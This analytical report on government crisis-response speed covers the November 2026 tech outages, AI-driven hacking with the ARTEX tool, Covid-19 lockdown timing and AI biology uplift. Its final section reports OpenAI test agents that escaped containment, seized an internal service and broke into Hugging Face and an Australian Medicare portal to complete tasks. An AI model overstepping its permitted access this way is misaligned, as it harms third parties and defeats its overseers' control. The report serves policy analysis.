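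A better trigger for disconnection would have three conditions: the attack works on ordinary setups, somebody has publicly demonstrated it, and no fix is available. By the evening of 20 October, anyone could see that the last two were true. But PHP's developers were keeping the affected versions and setups secret until the fix came out, so a government would have had to ask them whether the attack worked on ordinary setups.

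## The outages of November 2026: several disruptions at once

Over five days in November 2026, technical failures cut off Microsoft's email service, stopped flights across the United States and slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. US officials said the failures were separate and none was a cyberattack. But they couldn't be sure of that when the failures began, and criminals and foreign spies were using AI to attack other organisations that autumn.

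### What failed, and for how long

Microsoft's outage began on Thursday 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Most users couldn't open their mailboxes. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and Japanese officials had trouble with the system they use for daily work.

The fault came from a bug in an update that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services. The bug appeared only under heavy load. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved the traffic of its meeting service, Teams, onto those servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason, as ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains. When some servers failed, their traffic overloaded the others. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage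 came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that recovery took longer because engineers had to find the bug and then restart the servers twice.

On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that network equipment had started sending inconsistent data at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern time. Controllers shut down the affected systems, and the FAA issued its order at 3:54 p.m., about 18 minutes after the problem began. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) gives both times. The FAA didn't need to know the cause first, because keeping planes on the ground was the safe response to either a fault or an attack.

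A contractor was installing a router at an FAA radio site in Arkansas. The installation led to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded an older system and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude flights. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026).

| Organisation | Disruption (Eastern time) | Stated cause |
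|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November, 11:20 a.m., to 13 November, 11:10 a.m. | Hidden bug, extra traffic and failed containment |
| FAA | 13 November, 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. | Router installation that overloaded an older system |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November, morning to about 6:30 p.m. | Bug in software released that day |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance |

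The three largest disruptions happened one after another, but the recovery and investigation overlapped. Microsoft's main outage ended more than four hours before the FAA's began, and flights had resumed long before JPMorgan's payments slowed. Microsoft didn't restore every service until Saturday. On Tuesday, when the systems at Apple and the NSA failed, Duffy still had no root cause for the FAA failure.

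### Ruling out a common attack

The right priorities depended on whether the failures had a common cause. If one attacker was responsible, the government needed to search other networks for the same intruder and warn organisations whose systems hadn't failed yet. If the failures were separate, each owner could concentrate on its own repairs.

The first denials of an attack came quickly. Microsoft said on 13 November, about a day into its outage, that it had no indication of malicious activity, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said much the same about the FAA within hours of the ground stop, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). On the day of its outage, JPMorgan ruled out an attack, and an FBI official traced the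 fault to that day's software release, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*.

Officials took longer to reach a view on the whole series. On 16 November Mullin said he was 98% confident that there had been no cyberattack. By 18 November, six days after the first outage began, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton was denying any attack without giving a probability. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes Marcus Rogers, who runs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, objecting to such denials: "if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?"

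Rogers has a point, but investigators can find evidence against an attack before they understand a fault. If a network fails just as a contractor connects a router, the router is a more likely cause than an attack by a foreign state. Mullin's own reasons were weaker. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) quotes him saying that nobody had claimed responsibility and that investigators saw no suspicious traffic or "footprints". But a government preparing for war would have no reason to claim responsibility, and a skilled intruder tries not to leave traces.

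T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". How improbable it was depends on how often large outages normally happen. If they occur independently and average one a week, about 3% of years would include a week with six or more, but if they average two a week, 58% of years would. There doesn't seem to be an agreed count of such outages, and journalists probably report smaller failures more readily once they are looking for a pattern.

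The failures could also have clustered without an attacker. In CBS News' *Outage after outage*, Klyne Smith of Southern Methodist University points out that companies upgrade their systems before the holiday shopping season. Senator Mark Warner and Clayton both blamed pressure to patch old systems quickly. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, was "fairly confident" of this explanation but conceded that there was no conclusive evidence.

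The published causes support the broader explanation that organisations were changing complicated systems, but they don't show that all the organisations were rushing to install security fixes. The FAA's contractor was replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable. Microsoft's bug was worse on newer servers with more processor cores, and the company's tests had missed it because they mostly used less powerful machines. So ageing equipment helps explain the FAA's failure but not Microsoft's. The NSA outage fits the patching explanation best, since Clayton said patching had kept some systems there from restarting.

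Mullin also relayed a theory that AI programs were rewriting code faster than old systems could cope with. He attributed it to a technology expert he wouldn't name and gave no technical evidence. Three days before the ground stop, the FAA had greatly expanded an AI tool for planning air traffic, but Duffy and the tool's maker both said it wasn't involved.

### The attacks that did use AI

On the day of the ground stop, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after attackers adopted it, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three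 hours. Three hours isn't a typical time for these intrusions.

Attackers also used ARTEX in October after compromising ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT companies. They attempted to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, according to an FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), though some reports say that these logins succeeded. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That is about 7% of the attempts, but the true share may be higher.

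On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase since September in AI-assisted attacks, some of which had made services unavailable or breached systems. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the attackers worked faster, more persistently and at low cost, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes.

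South Korea's financial regulator counted 40 hacking incidents at 37 financial firms between 30 September and 3 November, or more than one a day. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* warns against treating these as 40 AI attacks, because the count covers every reported incident. The FBI did link AI tools to attacks on three South Korean banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. Those attacks exposed the data of about 67,000 people.

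| Events | Attack? | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX intrusions described by the FBI, including three South Korean banks | Yes | Yes |
| Rise in incidents reported by the NCSC | Yes | Yes |
| 40 incidents at 37 South Korean firms | Yes | Not established for the total |
| Microsoft, FAA and JPMorgan outages | No evidence | No evidence |

On 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton, who also leads the White House task force on advanced AI. They warned that AI was making it much easier to find and exploit weak software and that "our defences are not keeping pace". They asked for defensive AI tools sooner and for security standards for AI agents.

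The NCSC's annual figures give some support to sceptics. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports and helped with 337 incidents, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) reports that it handled 429 incidents the year before, 204 of them nationally significant. Unless the agency changed how it counts incidents, it handled fewer serious ones while AI tools were spreading. It also found that AI had not enabled a new class of attack in any real incident, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

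But those figures stop just before the increase the NCSC reported in November. Its head, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The senators are probably right that attacks have become faster and more numerous since the summer, but it is less clear how much more damage they have done. Still, even familiar attacks can overwhelm a government if enough of them arrive before its experts have dealt with the last ones.

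### Why waiting times grow so fast

Suppose a government has one team of specialists that handles crises in the order they arrive. Each crisis takes the team 3 days on average. If a crisis arrives every 6 days on average, the team is busy half the time. The mean wait before it can start on a new crisis is:

mean wait = days of work × share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy)

The figures in this example are invented.

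| Work per crisis | Average time between crises | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Wait plus work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 days | 50% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 3 days | 4 days | 75% | 9 days | 12 days |
| 2 days | 4 days | 50% | 2 days | 4 days |

Crises are only one and a half times as frequent in the second case as in the first, but the wait triples because the team has fewer free days to catch up. If serious harm follows a week after the first sign, the average crisis now reaches that point before anyone starts work on it. Cutting the work to 2 days shortens the response to each crisis and makes the team less likely to be busy when the next one starts.

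The formula assumes that crises arrive at random and independently, and that the time they take to resolve varies at random, with many short and a few very long. It also assumes that the team works on one crisis at a time and that conditions stay the same for a long period. If every crisis took exactly 3 days, the average waits would be half as long.

Crises that share a cause don't arrive independently. Suppose they still average one every 6 days but come in groups of three, with a group every 18 days. The mean wait rises from 3 days to 9, because two of the three must wait for another. But a shared cause can also reduce the work, as when one PHP fix served governments everywhere. If the team could handle each group as a single 3-day job, the mean wait would fall to about 14 hours. Finding a common cause early can therefore save time for everyone in the queue.

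### When an attacker chooses the timing

An attacker who already has access to several networks can deliberately cause several crises at once. The group Volt Typhoon has been inside the networks of US water, energy, transport and communications providers for more than five years, according to 72news.ru, a Russian news site summarising a report by Axios. US agencies attribute the group to the Chinese state. In February 2024 they said it was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, which China denies.

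Such an attacker has finished the slowest part of the attack cycle long before the strike. If three failures happen at once, a single team that needs 3 days for each would not start on the last until day 6. The attacker could also choose failures that hinder the response, such as the loss of repair crews' communications.

The group may not be able to shut down everything it has entered. An intruder in a water company's office computers may have no control over its pumps, and equipment differs from one company to the next. But AI agents could take over the work of adapting an attack to many different networks. The FBI says that ARTEX already lets small groups run several campaigns at once, though this is evidence about break-ins, not sabotage of power stations.

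Volt Typhoon also gives reason to doubt Mullin's argument about footprints. The group mostly uses stolen accounts and tools already on its victims' computers, so its activity can look like ordinary administration. It could strike during a run of genuine faults, when officials have become used to saying that nothing is wrong. There is no evidence that it did so in November.

Estimates of the danger are largely guesswork. The investment firm Bridgewater said in November that it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically disruptive attack within a year. That is a serious judgement from a firm with money at stake, but there is no record of similar attacks on which to base such a figure.

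### Surge staff, agreed priorities and separate teams

Governments can borrow staff from other agencies to shorten a queue, as the United States did in 2017, when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck within four weeks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency brought in thousands of people from elsewhere in the government. But GAO found that at the peak of the deployment, in October, 54% of staff did not hold the agency's "qualified" title for the roles they were working in.

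Untrained helpers can lengthen the queue. In the invented example with a crisis every 4 days, suppose the specialists spend an extra half day per crisis supervising newcomers who save them no time. Each crisis then takes 3.5 days of work instead of 3, and the mean wait rises from 9 days to 24.5. Surge staff are most useful if they have already trained for the job, or if they take over tasks that need no special knowledge, such as answering calls from the public.

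Agreed priorities help governments respond to the most dangerous crisis first. American fire agencies have used them for years. When there aren't enough crews for all the large wildfires, a national group of these agencies in Boise, Idaho, decides which fires get crews, giving priority to those that threaten human life. In 2021 the country stayed at its highest level of wildfire alert for more than two months, and many requests for crews went unfilled because there were too few firefighters, even with the fires ranked.

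If a third of the crises in the queue are urgent and the team always takes those next, the urgent ones wait 3 days on average instead of 9. The others wait 12, so the overall average stays the same. Officials will find it hard to tell which crises are urgent while they don't know the cause, but they can avoid some of that difficulty by ranking services by the harm an outage does. Restoring email at a hospital that is cancelling operations should come before restoring a hotel's booking app, whether the cause is a bug or a foreign spy.

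Separate command teams keep one crisis from pushing another off the agenda. In early 2021 the US government was dealing with two large hacking campaigns, one through software made by SolarWinds and the other through Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The White House set up a coordination group for each. But the same agencies, including CISA and the FBI, sat in both groups, so the groups drew on many of the same experts. GAO later found that the groups had improved coordination, but that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult.

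Adding a second team would speed up the response if its members were new staff, but not if they came from the existing team. With a crisis every 4 days, a second full team would cut the mean wait from 9 days to about half a day. Splitting the existing team into two, each working at half speed, would shorten the wait only to about 7.7 days, and each crisis would take 6 days of work, so the average time to finish would rise from 12 days to nearly 14.

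A small extra group could still be useful if its only job was to look for links between incidents. It would compare the timing, suppliers and recent changes of each failed system while engineers made repairs. In November, the group could have started on Friday afternoon, when the FAA's network failed a few hours after Microsoft's main outage ended. Instead, each organisation separately denied that it had been attacked.

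## Covid-19 and engineered outbreaks: the cost of a week's delay

A government usually has weeks to respond to an epidemic, whereas it may have only minutes to respond to a missile or a falling market. But infections multiply while officials deliberate, so a week's delay at the start can lead to thousands more deaths. Britain's response to Covid-19 in early 2020 is an unusually well-documented example, because a public inquiry has examined who knew what and when.

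### From the first meeting to lockdown

SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the report by the chair of the Covid-19 inquiry. *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair COBRA, the government's crisis committee, until 2 March, and describes February as a "lost month".

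| Date in March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | First Covid-19 death in England |
| 9 | Italy imposes Europe's first lockdown |
| 12 | The government asks people with a fever or persistent cough to isolate |
| 13 | It is clear that there are several times more cases than officials had estimated |
| 16 | The government advises people to avoid social contact |
| 18 | Johnson receives a warning that London's intensive care beds will fill in 15 days |
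| 23 | Johnson orders a lockdown |

The lockdown came 61 days after SAGE first met. Much of that time went on detecting the epidemic and understanding its size. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames this on limited testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. By 13 March it was clear that merely slowing the virus risked overwhelming hospitals, but the lockdown didn't begin for another ten days.

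Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the official count on 12 March was 590 cases and 10 deaths. He said people struggled to grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large.

Even the 10 deaths implied far more infections than the official count of 590. About 1% of infected people died at the start of the first wave, as Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. If death came about three weeks after infection, 10 deaths suggest 1,000 infections three weeks earlier. Those 1,000 would have grown to 128,000 by 12 March if infections doubled every three days, or to about 18,000 if they doubled every five. Estimates from 10 deaths are very rough, but even the lower figure is 30 times the official count.

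### How fast a delay becomes expensive

While an epidemic grows unchecked, a delay multiplies infections by:

growth = 2^(days of delay / doubling time in days)

If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five.

| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Time for 100 intensive care patients to become 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 9 days |
| 3.6 days | 3.8 times | 11 days |
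| 5 days | 2.6 times | 15 days |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 18 days |

The last column is based on Whitty's warning to Johnson of 18 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence. London had 800 intensive care beds and Covid-19 patients already occupied more than 100, so three more doublings would fill them. Whitty's paper assumed a doubling time of 5 to 6 days. But Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day until 20–23 March. At that rate cases doubled every 3.6 days, which would have filled the beds in 11 days.

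The same paper said SAGE would need two to three weeks to understand how well the current measures were working. If they had no effect, daily infections would grow 14-fold to 55-fold in that time. A government that waited for the results before acting would probably have run out of hospital beds.

### Would a week have saved 23,000 lives?

In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that there would then have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Knock and colleagues produced this estimate using a model of care homes, hospitals and the wider community. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and antibody surveys, then changed the lockdown date in the model.

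| Start of lockdown | Estimated first-wave deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Locking down earlier might have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. By contrast, Knock and colleagues estimate that extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December.

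Arnold and colleagues used a simpler model based on the growth of confirmed cases. They estimate that locking down a week earlier would have led to 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. Their result follows almost directly from the growth rate. Cases growing 21% a day multiply by 3.8 in a week, so starting a week earlier would remove about three quarters of them. Knock and colleagues find a smaller effect, perhaps partly because their model includes care homes, where they think infections kept rising during lockdown.

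In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to the inquiry's claim that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* also points out that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore not an estimate of the effect of an earlier lockdown order alone. The inquiry's secretary conceded in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive, but said the finding rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

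According to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that nobody can test the model's assumptions and that many people had already cut their social contacts before 23 March. They also object that the modelling wasn't peer-reviewed, but this objection is weak because Knock and colleagues published their estimate in a peer-reviewed journal, *Science Translational Medicine*.

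The more serious challenge is that studies disagree about which measures worked. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown began. Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases were still growing by about 6% a day under the voluntary measures and fell only after the lockdown took effect. Deaths may be the better guide, since confirmed cases depend on who gets tested, but Wood had to estimate when each person was infected.

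If Wood is right, Britain might have avoided the lockdown, but the delay would still have done harm. If the voluntary measures that stopped the epidemic growing in the third week of March had started a week earlier, infections would have peaked at a much lower level. The inquiry also says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

According to a review of many studies cited by UnHerd (2025), lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. This is evidence against large effects from lockdown orders in general. But the average combines early and late lockdowns, so it can't be used to determine how much a week mattered in England, where the timing of voluntary measures would have changed too.

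Acting early can also do harm. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that British statistics tended to overstate the risk of the disease and understate the risks of the response. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government also imposed the autumn restrictions earlier. Still, if Arnold and colleagues are even roughly right, an earlier lockdown would have been shorter, so waiting didn't spare people the harms of restrictions.

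### What AI changes about an outbreak

A virus spreads at a pace that depends on biology and human contact. An infected person has to become infectious and then meet somebody else. A common approximation is:

doubling time = days between one infection and the next × ln 2 / ln *R*

Knock and colleagues estimated that *R*, the number of people each case infects, was 2.8 in England before any restrictions. If one infection led to the next after five days, cases would double about every 3.4 days. Faster computers don't make people infectious sooner, but an AI agent that finds a software flaw can attack thousands of machines within minutes.

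AI could also shorten the response window by helping more people to cause outbreaks, several of which could then need the same laboratories and specialists at once. An outbreak with more starting points is also larger when it begins. If eight infected travellers enter a country instead of one, the outbreak starts three doublings ahead. At three days per doubling, the government has nine fewer days to respond.

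These are possibilities, and there is little direct evidence on whether AI gives untrained people the necessary skills. The best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

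The AI group did no better on the main measure, which was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached each of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, except one. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean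 AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The trial is limited evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Participants had a few hours' training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. They did separate tasks in a laboratory that was already equipped, so the trial didn't test whether anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. That might make the results look more alarming than they should. But trained biologists are better at spotting a model's mistakes, so AI might help them more than it helped these novices.

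The models in the trial are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and point to newer biology systems that make fewer errors. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The participants used it without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models gave those novices modest help at most that summer, but this is weak evidence of what later models can do.

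### Finding an outbreak sooner

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak a week earlier lets a government respond when it is a fifth as large. Testing wastewater can provide this warning, because infected people shed some viruses before they see a doctor, or without ever falling ill. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any case of paralysis appeared there. Health officials offered young children in the city an extra vaccine dose that August. A sewage sample doesn't identify who is infected, though, and a laboratory looking only for known viruses could miss a new one.

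Genomic surveillance, the routine reading of viruses' genetic code, can distinguish a new variant from an old one. Britain did more of it than almost any other country in 2020, but the results still took time to interpret. Scientists recognised the importance of the faster-spreading Alpha variant in December, although the earliest known sample dated from September. The inquiry found that all four governments of the United Kingdom then failed to act until infections were critically high.

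AI could help most with interpretation, by flagging an unusual cluster of illness or a variant that is displacing others. But better software would have saved Britain little time in early 2020. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan news and other data for outbreaks, alerted its clients to the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, a service run by human editors, had reported them the day before. Both warnings came about 12 weeks before Britain locked down.

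### Triggers for restrictions

A trigger agreed in advance could shorten the delay between warning and action. On 5 October 2020 the Welsh government received advice that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not start until 23 October. Under Germany's "emergency brake" law of April 2021, restrictions applied automatically once a district had recorded more than 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week for three days running. Infections soon fell, but vaccination and warmer weather were helping too.

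Choosing what to measure is the hard part. Reported cases were a poor guide in March 2020 because few people could get tested. Hospital admissions are more reliable but lag behind infections. If admissions reflect infections from nine days earlier, and infections double every three days, the epidemic is already eight times larger than admissions indicate. The threshold then has to be an eighth of the level the government wants to avoid, which will look like an overreaction to anyone who sees only the day's figures.

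Officials may again have planned for the wrong virus, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse. A trigger could start mass testing, advice to work from home and a cabinet meeting within 24 hours, while ministers would still decide whether to impose a lockdown. A false alarm would then cause a few days' inconvenience.

### Vaccines in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 group of wealthy democracies backed the 100 Days Mission. It aims to have safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency. Britain approved the first Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, 307 days after the WHO declared the outbreak an emergency.

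Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Testing the vaccine in people and manufacturing it took most of the following months, and AI can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. AI may be more useful before an outbreak, by helping scientists design vaccines for virus families they don't yet know how to protect against.

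Preparing vaccines in advance has already saved time. In early 2025 Uganda started a trial of a candidate vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak, because doses already existed. This shows that a trial can start quickly, but not that the whole process, through to approval, can take 100 days. In August 2025 the US government began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the first Covid-19 vaccine that Britain approved. Britain, by contrast, has committed about £1 billion to vaccines, treatments, testing and surveillance, and has a ten-year partnership with Moderna, according to Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

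Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late on its own. An epidemic that doubles every three days can double 33 times in that period, enough in theory to turn one infection into more infections than there are people in the world. Governments would need early restrictions to hold infections down until the vaccine arrived.

### Britain's 2025 exercise

Britain tested its pandemic plans in 2025 with Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of participants from all four UK nations. According to a ministerial statement to Parliament, the scenario was an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants worked through the outbreak's emergence, containment and mitigation.

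Early findings from Exercise Pegasus informed the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced a 2011 plan for influenza. The government promised the full report for winter 2026, about a year after the live exercise. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls for such reports within three months of an exercise's end, and an action plan within six. With an earlier report, hospitals and councils could have started using the lessons about detecting and containing an outbreak months sooner. Ministers can argue that Pegasus wasn't over, because a final phase on recovery was due in summer 2026, as a minister explained in the House of Lords' *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, but those lessons didn't depend on that phase.

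## AI agents' break-ins in 2026: late notice to governments and emergency plans

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had not intended either break-in, and the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. The agents took hours, but it took nine days for anyone to trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, and 83 days for the Australian government to hear about the break-in at its website.

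Governments can often identify a foreign missile or a new virus with their own instruments, but the best evidence of what an AI agent did may be in its developer's records. A government may therefore not know whom to stop until the developer checks those records and reports what it finds.

### Hugging Face: warning signs from May

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The dates below come mainly from that report.

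| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees test agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of one of its internal services, and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
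| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
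| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The US government could have started looking for the attacker by 16 July, when Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the government couldn't have known whose agents to stop until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, and the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026).

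OpenAI could have prevented the attack if it had taken the earlier signs more seriously. On 5 July, it still had six days to do so. Responders removed some of the agents' access and reported a software flaw to its maker, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize how much the agents were communicating with one another. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the company admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

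The two companies connected the cases less than a day after comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen login details in its agents' files that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. If one government office had received both OpenAI's findings of 5 July and Hugging Face's report, it might have suspected the link by 16 July. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents were still running and broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

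There is some evidence that AI made this attack faster. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an estimate by unnamed people familiar with the matter that a talented hacker would typically have needed a couple of weeks for work that took the models hours. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. A government that needed one working day to meet and another to agree on a response would have met after much of that work was done.

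Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with proprietary models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. AI companies could avoid this delay by approving trusted defenders before an emergency.

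### The Medicare portal: 54 days unnoticed, then 29 days unreported

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had been researching public spending on health care. It opened files that weren't public, but OpenAI says there is no evidence that it saw patient records. The break-in happened early on 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

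| Stage | Australian dates | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but doesn't tell Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email sits unread | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Services Australia checks the claim and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. If it discovered the incident that day, about 61% of the time between the break-in and the shutdown passed before discovery, 33% between discovery and OpenAI's disclosure, and 6% during the government's own procedures. OpenAI may have found the incident earlier, which would make the first share smaller and the second larger.

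Australia could have acted on the day of the break-in if its own monitoring had detected it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why it hadn't, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without that detection, the government's first chance to act came at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, when OpenAI emailed an address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day, missed the email on the first day and found it on Friday afternoon. They started testing OpenAI's claim on Monday.

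The technical response was fairly quick after that. On Tuesday the agency confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate at 5:26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The minister's advisers did not get a briefing until Thursday, and the prime minister's office heard nothing until Saturday. Delegation worked well here because the agency's executives could close a statistics site themselves, and closing it did little harm.

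But the same slow reporting would have been dangerous in a larger incident. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year, also heard only on Saturday, though its staff might have known what records to request from OpenAI. The government and OpenAI had also had an earlier opportunity to talk when Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

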